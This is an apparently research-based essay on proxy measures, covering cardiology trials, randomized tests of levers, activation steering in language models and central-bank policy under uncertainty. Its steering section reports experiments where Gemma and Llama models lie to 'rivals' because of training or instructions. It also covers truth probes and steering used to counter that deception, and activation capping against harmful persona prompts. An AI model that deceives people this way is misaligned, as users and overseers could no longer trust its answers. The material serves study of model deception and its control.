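Studies of other ways to raise haemoglobin offer better clues. The PIVOTAL trial compared high and low doses of intravenous iron in dialysis patients who were also taking ESAs. The patients given more iron needed less of the ESA, and fewer of them died or had major cardiovascular events, as one would expect if ESA doses do harm. But Babitt and colleagues point out that the benefit could also have come from correcting the iron deficiency, from both the correction and the lower ESA doses, or from another mechanism.

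A newer class of pills, the HIF-PHIs, makes the body produce more of its own erythropoietin. They raise haemoglobin about as much as ESAs do, so if ESAs were harmful for some reason specific to them, the pills should be safer. Overall, the pills have done about as well as ESAs on serious outcomes, and in some studies of patients not on dialysis they did worse. Changing the drug therefore does not necessarily solve the problem. These results don't prove that a ceiling on haemoglobin is the right remedy, because the pills may have side effects of their own and both treatments work through erythropoietin.

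Another possibility is that anaemia is mostly a sign of how ill a patient is. Correcting it would then not help the heart at any dose, and the only reasons to treat it would be to relieve fatigue and avoid transfusions. Babitt and colleagues leave this open too. They are unsure whether anaemia only accompanies the other bad outcomes, or causes them but the harms of ESAs outweigh the benefits of correcting it.

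KDIGO's advice covers several of these possibilities. It recommends that doctors keep haemoglobin at or below 11.5 g/dL, use the lowest ESA dose that works, and treat iron deficiency and other correctable causes before starting an ESA. It also recommends the same ceiling for HIF-PHIs, as a precaution in case the haemoglobin level itself matters.

A trial to separate the effect of the haemoglobin level from that of the dose would have to bring patients to the same level with different amounts of the drug, without changing anything else that affects the heart. The ceiling reduces the harm under either explanation, because aiming lower reduces both the haemoglobin level and the dose. There was no similar compromise for HDL, since a smaller rise would still have prevented nothing. But if the dose does the harm, the ceiling makes a patient who reached 12.5 g/dl on a small dose give up some energy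 for no reason.

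## How can the two failures be told apart before the proxy is pushed far?

Thousands of patients had taken the drugs before researchers learned that raising HDL didn't bring the intended benefit and that high haemoglobin targets were risky. A much smaller push can often show whether changing a proxy affects its goal at all, but it usually can't show how far the proxy can safely be pushed.

### A small randomized push

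Suppose a developer wants to know whether lengthening an answer improves it. She takes a set of answers, tosses a coin for each, and adds 50 words if it lands heads. Experts then grade every answer without seeing its reward-model score. The average grade of the lengthened answers minus that of the others estimates R(50), the effect of a 50-word push, and dividing this difference by 50 estimates the slope.

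The coin matters because informative answers tend to be long. Assigning answers by coin toss makes the two groups equally informative on average, so a difference in grades must come from the added words or from chance.

A clearly positive slope means the link is real, and the developer can go on to ask where the edge is. A slope near zero points to a mistaken link, and a negative slope means that pushing does harm. (In medicine, inherited gene variants sometimes provide a similar test without a drug.)

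The test gets expensive as the push gets smaller. If the goal has a standard deviation of σ and each group has n cases, the difference between the group averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). For an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level, the effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors. With a slope of β and a push of u, each group therefore needs

n ≈ 15.7σ²/(βu)²

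Detecting an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation requires about 1,570 cases per group. Pushing the proxy half as far halves the effect and quadruples the number of cases needed, to about 6,280 per group.

Two changes to the design can reduce the sample size needed. If it is safe to lower the proxy as well as raise it, comparing a push of +u with one of −u doubles the difference, so about 390 cases per group are enough. Developers can also run each prompt with and without the push. If the two results have a correlation of 0.9, about 157 prompts are enough.

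A tiny push that seems to do nothing is weak evidence of a mistaken link. With 1,570 cases per group, the 95% confidence interval extends 0.07 standard deviations on either side of the estimate. Even with an estimate of zero, if the eventual push would be ten times as large and the effect grows in proportion, the full effect could be as large as 0.7 standard deviations. It is better to test with the largest push already known to be safe, and to decide beforehand how small a slope would make the lever not worth using.

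### Why the edge is harder to find

Any push inside the safe range gives information about the slope, but if the curve is kinked, it gives none about the edge of that range, however many cases one measures.

To find the point where the relationship between the proxy and the goal breaks down, one needs either a theory that predicts it, such as the formula Gao and colleagues fitted to best-of-n sampling, or measurements taken as the proxy is pushed close to that point.

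### Reading and steering a language model

Experiments on the internal states of language models can show both failures with few resources. A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers and revises the list at every layer. The list at a given layer is the model's internal state at that layer. In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, the list has 3,584 numbers and there are 28 layers.

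A direction is another list of the same length. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives a single number, the reading along that direction. To find a direction for flattery, researchers can take the average internal state over flattering answers and subtract the average over other answers. They can also train a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the internal state whether a concept is present, and use its weights as the direction. Both methods rely on correlation.

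Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the internal state while the model runs:

new state = old state + α × direction

Steering with a positive α always raises the reading at that layer, but the model's behaviour may or may not change. The reading is thus a proxy for the behaviour, and steering changes it by a known amount. Researchers can repeat the same prompt at many steering strengths, which they can't do with patients.

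### Directions that predict behaviour but don't control it

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, found that a more accurate measurement can be less effective for changing a model's behavior. The experiment is a game in which the prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. The model should tell allies the truth and rivals the opposite. One version of Gemma-2-9B learned to do this from rewards and lied to rivals in every evaluated trial.

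Jayabahu trained one probe to predict the true bit from conversations with allies, and another from conversations with both allies and rivals. With allies, the true bit is always the answer the model should give, so training on those conversations alone can't separate the two. In the final layer, the ally probe ranked the rival conversations almost perfectly backwards, while the mixed probe ranked them perfectly.

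But steering along the mixed probe's direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers to rivals truthful, even when the added vector was 1.35 times as long as a typical internal state. Steering along the ally probe's direction at comparable strengths did change answers.

The contrast also appeared in a version of Gemma that lied because it was instructed to. When the bit was 1, it told rivals the truth 42% of the time without steering. Steering along the mixed direction could move this figure only between 37% and 52%, while steering along the ally direction moved it between 16% and 93%. The ally direction may be closer to the answer the model is about to give, but the experiment doesn't establish this.

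A flat response at one strength or layer doesn't show that the response will be flat at others. In a Qwen2.5-14B model that had learned to lie, the mixed direction raised the same figure from 0 to 57%, but only with a vector 2.18 times as long as a typical internal state. No one had tested Gemma at that strength. In the instructed Gemma model, both directions worked about equally well at layers 8 and 16, where they were nearly identical, and neither had much effect at layer 40 of 42.

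*Representation Without Control* (Walsh and Barkett, 2026) starts from what economists call the realization effect, the finding that gamblers and investors tend to take more risk after a loss on paper and less after a loss they have settled. Walsh and Barkett built a direction in Gemma 3 4B from 756 pairs of prompts that described either an open or a settled outcome. The direction also separated the two kinds of outcome in new prompts.

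They then asked the model for a wager between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs. A reading one standard deviation higher went with a wager 84 francs higher, but the difference shrank to 5 francs and was no longer statistically significant after they controlled for features of the prompt, such as its subject and the amount at stake.

Steering led to a similar conclusion. On average, wagers rose by 7 to 15 francs at all five strengths, whether the push was toward "settled" or toward "open", and the median change was always zero. The median alone would be weak evidence, because it can stay at zero even if nearly half of the answers change. The rise in both directions is stronger evidence, because if the steered feature controlled the wagers, reversing the push should reverse its effect.

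However, the push may have been too weak to change how the model understood the prompt, in which case the result can't show much about how that understanding affects its wagers. In a separate check with a slightly different direction, steering had only a small effect. The model labelled outcomes as settled 14.0% of the time without steering, 19.8% with a push toward "settled" and 12.0% with an equal push the other way.

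### Why a readable direction may have no effect

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, explain weak steering with a formula. A model gives each possible next word a score, and converts the scores into probabilities. For a small push, the change in the probability of words that express a concept is the product of three quantities:

- **Capacity** is how much the push changes the scores, measured by their standard deviation.
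- **Responsiveness** is √(P(1 − P)), where P is the probability that the next word expresses the concept. It is small when the concept is very unlikely or almost certain.
- **Alignment** is the correlation between the changes in the scores and whether each word expresses the concept.

If capacity, responsiveness or alignment is near zero, steering has almost no effect. In tests with four models and 50 concepts, low capacity reduced the effect by 84% and low responsiveness by 95%. With low alignment, steering could suppress the concept it was supposed to promote.

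Capacity is often low because most directions have little effect on later layers. At a typical layer, about 23 to 47 directions, roughly 1% of the total, account for most of the sensitivity. Training a probe doesn't favor these directions, since it rewards only correct predictions.

Shafran and Geva therefore trained "causal probes", which may use only the 128 directions with the highest capacity. Depending on the model, the median improvement in steering was between 17% and 118%, on a score that combines expression of the concept with fluency. Accuracy at detecting the concept fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. The researchers chose the best of 14 strengths for every probe, so steering more strongly with the ordinary probes wouldn't have made them match the causal probes. This supports the advice to repair a poor lever, although a plain difference between averages often steered about as well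 as the causal probes.

The formula also shows why the result can depend on context. In one prompt, box A is blue, box B is green, and the question is what colour box A is. Steering toward "green" at the earlier word "green" had 3.2 times as much effect as steering at the end, even though capacity was highest there. More generally, the best direction for a concept in one context kept at most 40% of its alignment in another.

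A slope measured in one context may be wrong for another, and an average slope of zero can result from gains in some contexts cancelling out losses in others. The test cases should come from the contexts where people will use the lever.

### Directions that work up to a point

Other directions do control behaviour, and steering along them shows where regime breakdown begins. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviours at strengths from 1 to 20. GPT-4.1 scored how strongly each answer showed the trait. As steering strength increased, the scores generally rose, peaked at low to moderate strengths and then fell, while coherence and relevance declined throughout.

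The best steering strength depended on the behaviour and on the data used to build the direction. Personality traits began to decline early as strength increased, while some formatting habits benefited from stronger steering. For a vegan persona, directions built from more examples worked at higher strengths.

The separation between the positive and negative examples had almost no correlation with how well steering worked (r = −0.045), so one has to steer with a direction to find out whether it works.

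In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for the rise and fall. They measured preference and utility as they steered Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B. Preference is how strongly the model favours one side of a concept, such as a positive restaurant review over a negative one. Utility is how likely it is to give a valid answer of either kind. Preference grew almost linearly under small pushes and later levelled off, while utility was highest near zero push and then declined.

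Their idea is that training prepares later layers for a limited region of internal states. A small push stays near this region, while a large push leaves it, and the later layers then handle the state less reliably. If m is the strength of the push, the formula for preference is

preference = (αm + β) · D(m) + b

Here, α is the initial effect of the push, β and b are constants, and D(m) measures how well the later layers can still handle the state. D(m) is close to 1 near the familiar region and falls as the push grows.

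The formula fits most of the measured curves with R² above 0.95, but it has up to nine adjustable constants, and the researchers fitted it to the whole curve. A close fit doesn't show that states really leave such a region, or that measurements from small pushes could have predicted the edge.

### What it costs to see the curve bend

A simple version of their formula shows how difficult that prediction would be. Suppose the response is αm/(1 + m²/L), which starts as a straight line and peaks at m = √L. Suppose also that the straight line, if extended to m = √L, would raise the goal by one standard deviation. The table applies the sample-size formula to detecting that the push has an effect and to detecting that the effect has fallen short of the straight line.

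| Push, as a share of the peak | Effect, in standard deviations | Cases per group to detect the effect | Cases per group to detect the bend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 1,600 | 16 million |
| 20% | 0.19 | 425 | 265,000 |
| 50% | 0.40 | 98 | 1,570 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 63 | 63 |

The last column is optimistic because it is calculated as if the slope of the straight line were known exactly. Even so, one has to go halfway to the peak before the bend is as easy to detect as the effect was at 10%.

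The numbers depend on the shape of the curve. At 10% of the way to the peak, this curve is 1% below the straight line, while the best-of-n curve that Gao and colleagues fitted is 5% below it.

### Setting a limit and testing it on new data

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, set limits on steering according to how much general ability the model may lose. The experiment covered seven behaviours, including flattery and refusal, in four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each behaviour was pushed in both directions, giving 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction.

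For each one, Raj chose the strength that changed the behaviour most without lowering accuracy on any of three benchmarks by more than a set maximum of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. To be cautious, Raj used the lower confidence limit of the change in accuracy rather than the estimate. If no useful strength stayed within the maximum, Raj chose zero. Raj then kept these settings fixed and tested them on new questions.

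| Budget | Combinations with a nonzero push | Kept the behavioural effect and stayed within budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

Across all budgets, the average behavioural effect was almost the same size on the new questions as on the old ones. The limits on lost ability were less reliable. At the 1-point budget, 23 of the 24 pushes still changed the behaviour, but only 9 stayed within the budget. Confirming that a push was within the limit was therefore much harder than confirming that it worked, even after the loss had been measured on more than a thousand questions per benchmark.

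The other 15 pushes may have failed the test without doing more than a point of damage. If steering turns 3% of answers from right to wrong and another 3% from wrong to right, the true loss is zero, but with 1,500 questions the lower confidence limit is still more than a point below zero. Raj acknowledges that the low figure may partly reflect this uncertainty. Choosing the strongest push that passes also favours pushes that passed by luck.

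The budgets covered only the three protected benchmarks. With the settings chosen for the 3-point budget, average accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by 10.2 points. The individual results are very uncertain, because each test used only 64 questions, and only 14 of the 56 declines were clear on their own. The models also became worse at predicting ordinary text, especially under stronger pushes. Pushing may therefore damage mathematical ability much sooner than it damages the protected abilities.

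### Staying within the ordinary range

We can avoid searching for the edge by keeping the proxy within values that occur without any push. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Assistant Axis* with a direction that separates a model's usual assistant persona from the characters it can play. When they steered models slightly away from the assistant, the models took on other roles more readily. Under extreme steering, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 2 27B both shifted to mystical, theatrical prose.

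Lu and colleagues then introduced activation capping, which steers the model only when its reading falls too low:

new reading = the larger of the old reading and τ

The threshold τ is the 25th percentile of readings from 912,000 responses, which is about the average for the ordinary assistant. Readings below τ rise to τ, and all others stay the same. The reading therefore stays within its usual range, but its combination with the rest of the internal state may still be unusual.

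Capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% on 1,100 prompts that tried to get Qwen 3 32B or Llama 3.3 70B to adopt a harmful persona, with no overall loss on four tests of ability. The researchers chose the layers and threshold using the same tests whose results they report, so the true benefit may be somewhat smaller. They also replayed several troubling conversations with the cap in place, and the models gave safer replies.

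This approach suits goals that need the proxy to stay near its usual value. It can't produce a level of the goal that requires an unusually high value of the proxy.

### Side effects and missing answers

The side effects of a push can make a mistaken link look real or hide a real one. Control pushes can help to separate these side effects from the effect of the link itself. Raj compared each steering direction with three kinds of control: random directions of the same length, directions built from the same examples with shuffled labels, and random directions that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts about as much as the real direction did. The real directions raised the average probability of the intended choice by 12.4 percentage points, while the controls had almost no effect, which rules out general disruption as the main cause of the increase.

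A push can also affect which results researchers can measure. Walsh and Barkett needed exactly two whole numbers from the model, one for the wager and one for its appetite for risk. The model failed to provide them in 222 of 648 responses at a strength of −50. If researchers drop such responses, the two groups may no longer be comparable, even if a coin toss or a matched design made them comparable at the start. Counting the failures as a separate outcome avoids this problem.

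It also helps to check that the push changed what it was supposed to change. Jayabahu tried to remove the information about the true bit from Gemma's internal state, and the model's behaviour stayed the same. But a newly trained probe could still recover the bit perfectly, so the information had not been removed, and the unchanged behaviour is no evidence about whether the model uses it.

### Delayed effects

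If the goal responds slowly, a short test can miss a real link between the proxy and the goal, as a two-year trial of anacetrapib would have. If only a quarter of the eventual effect has appeared when the test ends, detecting it takes 16 times as many cases as detecting the full effect.

The same problem occurs over a shorter span in language models, because steering can change later words without changing the next one. Shafran and Geva extend their formula to later positions by adding up the effects. They found that looking more than about nine positions ahead made little difference for most concepts.

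Harm can also be delayed. Most of Raj's behavioural tests ask the model to choose between two answers, so they can't show whether a longer reply goes wrong. When the models wrote freely, some replies from Llama 3.1 8B never ended. Those replies spoiled 12 of the 288 comparisons, even though the same settings had met the 3-point budget when Raj chose them.

### Floor effects

A lever may seem useless if the goal is already so low that it can hardly fall, or so rare that a real change is hard to see. Suppose a push multiplies the odds of a behaviour by 1.22. If half of the responses show the behaviour before the push, the share rises to 55%, and detecting the change takes about 1,570 cases per group. If only 1% show it, the share rises to 1.2%, and detecting the change takes about 36,000 cases per group.

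Shafran and Geva's responsiveness term describes the same effect. In their experiments, as long as the text stayed reasonably fluent, about 94.5% of the added probability went to words that were already among the most likely 2.5%. Cases where the goal has room to move both ways are therefore better tests.

A floor can also hide what kind of effect a push has. Jayabahu added the same vector in every trial, so a push that only makes the model answer "1" would look like honesty whenever the true bit was 1. It should also make the model less honest when the bit was 0, which would reveal the bias toward "1". But in those trials the instructed Gemma model already almost never told rivals the truth, so its honesty could hardly fall further.

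### When the goal measure is itself a proxy

The test works only if the push affects the measured goal only through the real one. If the measure also rises directly with the proxy, by k for each unit, the test estimates β + k instead of β. For example, if expert graders are slightly impressed by length, padding will seem to improve answers even when β is zero. Adding cases makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove this bias.

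Steering tests face this problem when they use multiple-choice answers to stand for ordinary behaviour. Raj had the models reply freely to 24 prompts for each of three behaviours, and another language model scored the replies from 0 to 4. As expected, the flattery score was 1.35 when steered down, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 when steered up. For refusal, steering down lowered the score, but steering up also lowered it slightly, from 2.62 to 2.51. For hallucination, steering in either direction raised the score from 1.86 to about 2.08.

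The multiple-choice tests overstated how well two of the three levers worked. The free-text scores are closer to the behaviour people care about, but they too come from a model, and Raj didn't check them against human judgements.

A measure can also change along with what it measures. Jayabahu gave Llama 3.1 8B different sets of instructions to deceive rivals and trained a new truth probe for each set. For one set, the new probe ranked the rival conversations almost backwards, scoring 0.08, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A probe trained once on a reference set of instructions scored 0.99 on the same conversations. Anyone relying on the new probe might have concluded that the instructions had removed the truth from the model's internal state.

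A fixed probe can do worse than a retrained one. When Gemma had to work out the bit from a comparison instead of reading it in the prompt, a fixed probe from the original game fell to 0.28 in one layer, while probes trained on the new task reached 1.00. Jayabahu recommends reporting both.

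## How far should a lever be pushed when the diagnosis is uncertain?

Tests seldom settle the diagnosis. A developer may be fairly confident that a lever works without knowing whether its link to the goal is real or where that link would break down, but she still has to decide how far to push the lever. Any push is wasted if the link is mistaken, and even if the link is real, a push only slightly larger than those already tested could go past the point where it breaks down.

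### A model with both doubts

The following model is an illustration, and its numbers don't describe any real lever. The link is real with probability p. If the link is real, a push of size u gains βu as long as the push stays short of the edge. A push beyond the edge eliminates the whole gain and causes a further loss of L. If the link is mistaken, a push of size u causes a loss of cu.

The validated range extends to v, and the edge of a real link lies somewhere beyond it. The link can be in doubt even inside this range, because the tests may have been noisy or used a biased measure of the goal. The edge has a constant hazard λ, which means that each small step du beyond v has a chance λ·du of crossing it if the earlier steps didn't. The average distance from v to the edge is then 1/λ.

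For pushes up to v, the expected gain is

V(u) = pβu − (1 − p)cu

This is a straight line through zero. It slopes upward if pβ exceeds (1 − p)c, so pushing is worthwhile only if

p > c/(β + c)

Beyond v, the probability that a real link hasn't yet broken down is S = exp(−λ(u − v)), and the expected gain is

V(u) = p[S(βu + L) − L] − (1 − p)cu

Its slope is pS[β − λ(βu + L)] − (1 − p)c. If the link is real and still intact, another unit of push gains β but has a chance of about λ of losing both the accumulated gain βu and the further L. At u = v, S equals 1, so going beyond the validated range is worthwhile only if

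p[β − λ(βv + L)] > (1 − p)c

When this condition holds, the best push is the one at which the slope has fallen to zero.

With β = 1, c = 0.5, v = 10, L = 50 and λ = 0.01, p must exceed 1/3 under the first rule and about 0.56 under the second.

| Probability that the link is real | Best push | Chance of crossing the edge, if the link is real | Expected gain | Expected gain from stopping at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
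| 0.3 | 0 | 0% | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0.4 | 10 | 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0% | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 15 | 5% | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| 0.7 | 25 | 14% | 6.4 | 5.5 |
| 0.8 | 34 | 21% | 9.5 | 7.0 |
| 0.9 | 42 | 28% | 13.0 | 8.5 |
| 1 | 50 | 33% | 17.0 | 10.0 |

### Whether to push, and how far

The rule for whether to push the lever at all does not depend on λ or L. Someone who is unsure of the link can therefore decide whether to use the lever without knowing anything about the edge, provided the push stays within the validated range.

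The distance depends heavily on the edge. The next table gives the best push for three hazards.

| Probability that the link is real | λ = 0.005 | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 36 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.6 | 63 | 15 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 109 | 34 | 10 |
| 1 | 150 | 50 | 10 |

At λ = 0.02 the best push never exceeds v, which is 10, even for someone who is certain of the link. That person expects the edge to be at 60 on average, which is 50 beyond v. For them, pushing past v is worthwhile only if this average distance, 1/λ, exceeds v + L/β, which is 60 here.

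So doubt about the link mainly determines whether to push, and doubt about the edge determines how far. But doubt about the link can also affect how far to push. At λ = 0.01, raising p from 0.6 to 0.9 nearly triples the best push, because the second rule weighs the possible gain from a real link against the loss from a useless push.

The larger pushes in the first table deserve some suspicion. Someone certain of the link who pushes to 50 has a two-in-three chance of gaining 50 and a one-in-three chance of losing 50. She could instead have gained 10 for sure. The gamble gains more on average, but a hospital or school that can't repeat it many times may reasonably prefer the certain 10.

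The hazard, λ, is also the hardest number to estimate, because tests on the safe side of a sharp edge give no information about it. Suppose the link is certain and λ is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.02. The best push is then about 17.5, with an expected gain of 10.4, and stopping at 10 gives up almost none of that gain. If λ is actually 0.02, a push of 50 has an expected loss of about 5.

Within the validated range, the best push is always either 0 or 10. For someone half sure of the link (p = 0.5), pushing only to 5 would halve the expected gain, from 2.5 to 1.25. At p = 0.3, it would halve the expected loss, but not pushing would avoid the loss entirely.

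This result is all-or-nothing because benefit and harm were both assumed to grow linearly with the push. Suppose instead that a useless push does harm of 0.05u², which is the same 5 at u = 10 but very little for a small push. The best push is then 10p/(1 − p), up to the limit of the validated range. That is 2.5 at p = 0.2, 4.3 at p = 0.3 and 10 at p = 0.5. A partial push makes sense when the first units do almost no harm if the link turns out to be mistaken. It makes no sense when every unit does the same harm, and even less when the first unit does most of the harm, as with a drug whose side effects appear at any dose.

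### Brainard's principle

Economists have studied a similar problem since Brainard (1967), in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, considered a policymaker who doesn't know exactly how strong a policy is. A central bank, for example, wants to close a gap x between inflation and its target. Each unit of its push u closes the gap by K, called the multiplier. The bank knows only that K has mean m and variance σ², and it wants to minimize the expected square of the gap that remains:

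E[(x − Ku)²] = (x − mu)² + σ²u²

The first term is the square of the average miss. The second is the uncertainty that the push itself creates, and it grows with the push. Setting the derivative to zero gives

u = mx/(m² + σ²)

A policymaker who knew that K equalled m would push by x/m. One who is uncertain about K should push by only m²/(m² + σ²) of that amount. If the multiplier's standard deviation σ is half its mean m, this fraction is 0.8, and if they are equal, it is 0.5.

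A policymaker wants to close a gap of 10, and the multiplier, or the effect of each unit of push, has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. A push of 10 closes the gap on average, but the expected squared miss is 25. A push of 8 falls 2 short on average, but it lowers the risk of a large miss and reduces the expected squared miss to 20.

In *Monetary policy and uncertainty* (1999), Batini, Martin and Salmon of the Bank of England point out that a smaller push can also have to last longer, because it leaves part of the gap for policymakers to deal with in the next period. The paper also distinguishes this kind of doubt from doubt about shocks that add to the outcome. Policymakers can ignore the latter when choosing a push, because the size of the push doesn't affect the size of those shocks.

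The principle appealed to central bankers. Fed chair Jerome Powell said in 2018 that "when unsure of the potency of a medicine, start with a somewhat smaller dose," according to the BBC's *US Fed chair Jerome Powell backs cautious path on rates*.

### A multiplier that may be zero

Powell's advice concerns a medicine that works but whose strength is unknown. A mistaken causal link is more like a medicine that may not work at all, and in that case the same mathematics leads to a different answer.

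Suppose the multiplier is k with probability p and zero otherwise, and that pushing is free. The expected squared gap is

p(x − ku)² + (1 − p)x²

The second term doesn't contain u. If the lever does nothing, the gap stays at x whatever the policymaker does, so the choice depends only on the case where the lever works. For any p above zero, the best push is x/k, the same as if the link were certain.

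Brainard's formula gives the same result. This multiplier has mean pk and variance p(1 − p)k², so the recommended push is pkx/(pk²), or x/k. With k = 1, p = 0.5 and a gap of 10, someone who used only the average multiplier of 0.5 would push by 20. Brainard's correction halves this to 10, the right push if the lever works. The correction prevents an overshoot, but it doesn't justify pushing less than if the link were certain.

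The decision model behaves the same way. If c = 0, p drops out of both rules, and the second reduces to β > λ(βv + L). Doubt about the link then doesn't change the best push, but doubt about the edge still does.

Caution about a possibly mistaken link therefore has to come from the cost of a useless push. If each unit costs c when the lever does nothing, measured on the same scale as the squared gap, the best push becomes

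u = x/k − (1 − p)c/(2pk²)

With x = 10, k = 1 and c = 5, the best push is 9.7 at p = 0.9, 7.5 at p = 0.5 and zero at p = 0.2 or below. Pushing at all is worthwhile only if p > c/(2kx + c). This condition has the same form as the first rule in the decision model, with 2kx in place of β because 2kx is the initial gain per unit of push when the lever works.

Before deciding to push gently, a developer who doubts a link should consider what would be lost if the push had no benefit. If nothing would be lost, pushing gently only gives up part of the possible benefit. In practice something usually is lost, because a push takes time, money or attention even when it does no direct harm.

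### Planning for the worst case

Both calculations need a value for p, and some economists doubt that policymakers can supply one. The usual alternative is to choose the policy whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Barlevy (2010), in *Robustness and Macroeconomic Policy*, applies this rule to Brainard's problem, assuming that the policymaker knows only the range in which the multiplier lies.

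If the multiplier's whole range is positive, the best push is the gap divided by the midpoint of the range. If the multiplier might be either positive or negative, the best push is zero. A small change in the range can therefore change the best push abruptly. For a gap of 10, the best push is 10 if the multiplier is between 0.1 and 1.9, but zero if it is between −0.1 and 2.1.

The result is even less helpful for a multiplier that is either k or zero. If a useless push has no downside, every push from zero to 2x/k has the same worst case, in which the lever does nothing, so the rule doesn't determine which to use. If a useless push has any downside, however small, the rule selects zero. Someone who followed it would abandon every lever whose link wasn't certain, including one that was 99% likely to work and had little downside. Barlevy doesn't reject worst-case planning, but he observes that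 it can sacrifice a lot in most situations for a slight improvement in the worst one.

### When caution backfires

Doing nothing is the safe option in Brainard's problem and in the decision model. When doing nothing is risky, uncertainty can call for a stronger push. *Monetary Policy with Uncertain Parameters* (Söderström, 2002) shows this for a central bank that doesn't know how persistent inflation is. Any inflation the bank leaves in place will carry over into the future by an unknown amount, so acting forcefully now reduces the uncertainty later.

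A simplified two-period version shows the mechanism. A push of u leaves a gap of x − ku, and in the next period this gap is multiplied by a persistence A with mean a and variance s². The push also has a cost of μu², which stands for lost output. The expected total loss is

(1 + a² + s²)(x − ku)² + μu²

and the best push is

u = kx/(k² + μ/(1 + a² + s²))

More uncertainty about persistence increases both s² and the best push. With x = 10, k = μ = 1 and a = 0.9, the best push rises from 6.4 when persistence is known to 7.4 when its standard deviation is 1. It rises because the variance multiplies the remaining gap, whereas in Brainard's problem it multiplies the push.

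If μ is zero, the best push is x/k however uncertain persistence is, because the bank has no reason to leave any of the gap open. Pinkwart (2010), in *Uncertainty About the Persistence of Inflation*, notes the same limit in Söderström's full model, where uncertain persistence changes the best push only if the bank also cares about output. Pinkwart adds that this limit depends on how Söderström sets up the model, which measures inflation as a deviation from its long-run average and assumes that persistence is independent of the other shocks. If the assumption is applied to inflation itself instead, and the inflation target is positive, uncertain persistence calls for a higher interest rate even when the bank cares only about inflation.

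In *The Monetary Policy Response to Uncertain Inflation Persistence*, Tetlow (2018) considers policymakers who believe that inflation persistence is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.76 and 1, with an average estimate of 0.88. Underestimating persistence does much more damage than overestimating it, so they do best to act as though it were about 0.94, which means reacting to inflation more strongly than the average estimate would justify. Policymakers planning for the worst case would go further and assume a persistence of 1.

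The same reasoning applies to a lever if the goal deteriorates when left alone. Suppose that when the link is real, each unit of push also prevents a loss of 0.5. In the decision model, β then rises from 1 to 1.5, and the probability needed to justify a push falls from 1/3 to 1/4. The deterioration is no reason to push a useless lever, which can't prevent it.

In *A Pitfall of Cautiousness in Monetary Policy*, Dupraz, Guilloux-Nefussi and Penalver (2020) object to Brainard's principle for a different reason. If firms foresee a shock and know the central bank will respond cautiously, they expect higher inflation and raise their prices, which leaves the bank with more inflation to bring down.

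Suppose a foreseen shock requires an interest-rate rise of 1 point, each point of interest lowers inflation by 1 point, and a cautious bank makes only 80% of the rise that seems necessary. If expectations were fixed, the bank would raise the rate by 0.8 points and leave inflation 0.2 points above target. But firms anticipate those 0.2 points, so the bank now needs a rise of 1.2 points. It raises the rate by 80% of that, or 0.96 points, and leaves inflation 0.24 points above target. Firms anticipate this too, and the process settles when the necessary rise is 1.25 points, the actual rise is 1 point and inflation is 0.25 points above target.

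The bank ends up raising the rate by the full point it wanted to avoid, and inflation is further from target than its caution alone would explain. If it had credibly promised to respond fully to foreseen shocks, it would have raised the rate by the same amount, but inflation would have been on target on average. Caution still makes sense for unforeseen shocks, because nobody has adjusted to them in advance. In a version of the model where news spreads slowly, the bank can be cautious at first but eventually has to move the rate just as far.

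This objection applies only when people anticipate the push and their reactions affect the goal. Firms do this, and teachers and pupils may, but an artery doesn't react to the dose expected next year. The size of the effect is also unclear. In an article for the Banque de France, the researchers acknowledge that their model is too simplified to estimate how much harm caution does.

Caution can also backfire when a later push may be impossible. In 2008 the US Federal Reserve first lowered interest rates in steps, then cut them almost to zero when the financial crisis worsened. Jefferson (2024), in *Economic Uncertainty and the Evolution of Monetary Policymaking*, says that the prospect of a long period at the lower limit, with little room for further cuts, strengthened the case for acting forcefully. Jefferson, who was vice chair of the Fed, concludes that high uncertainty sometimes calls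 for speed and sometimes for caution.

Söderström, and Dupraz and colleagues, disagree with Brainard about how hard to push a lever that works. In their models, interest rates are known to affect inflation. A strong push on a lever with no causal link to the goal would neither reduce future uncertainty nor keep expectations in check, at least once people noticed that it wasn't working. Their objections therefore weaken the case for small pushes, but not for checking first that the lever affects the goal.

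### What each misdiagnosis costs

The diagnosis can be wrong in two ways. Someone may mistake a useless lever for a useful one that was pushed too far, and keep using it under a cap. Or they may make the opposite mistake and discard a useful lever.

In the decision model, suppose someone makes the same choice every year. Using a useless lever, capped at 10, loses 5 a year. Discarding a useful one gives up 10 a year, and more if it was safe to push further. Discarding is the bigger mistake with these numbers, so a lever can be worth using even when its link is more likely mistaken than real.

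The mistakes may not last equally long, though. If it takes T₁ years to discover that a capped lever is useless and T₂ years to rediscover a useful lever after discarding it, pushing is worthwhile only if

p > cT₁/(βT₂ + cT₁)

p has to exceed 0.67 with 20 years for the capped lever and 5 for the discarded one, but only 0.11 with the times reversed.

Either mistake can last a long time. A discarded lever produces no new results, so it may stay discarded until someone has a separate reason to test it again. A capped lever does produce results, but people can notice the mistake only if they measure the goal. If they watch only the proxy and the cap, nothing looks wrong, because the proxy has risen and the push is within its limit.

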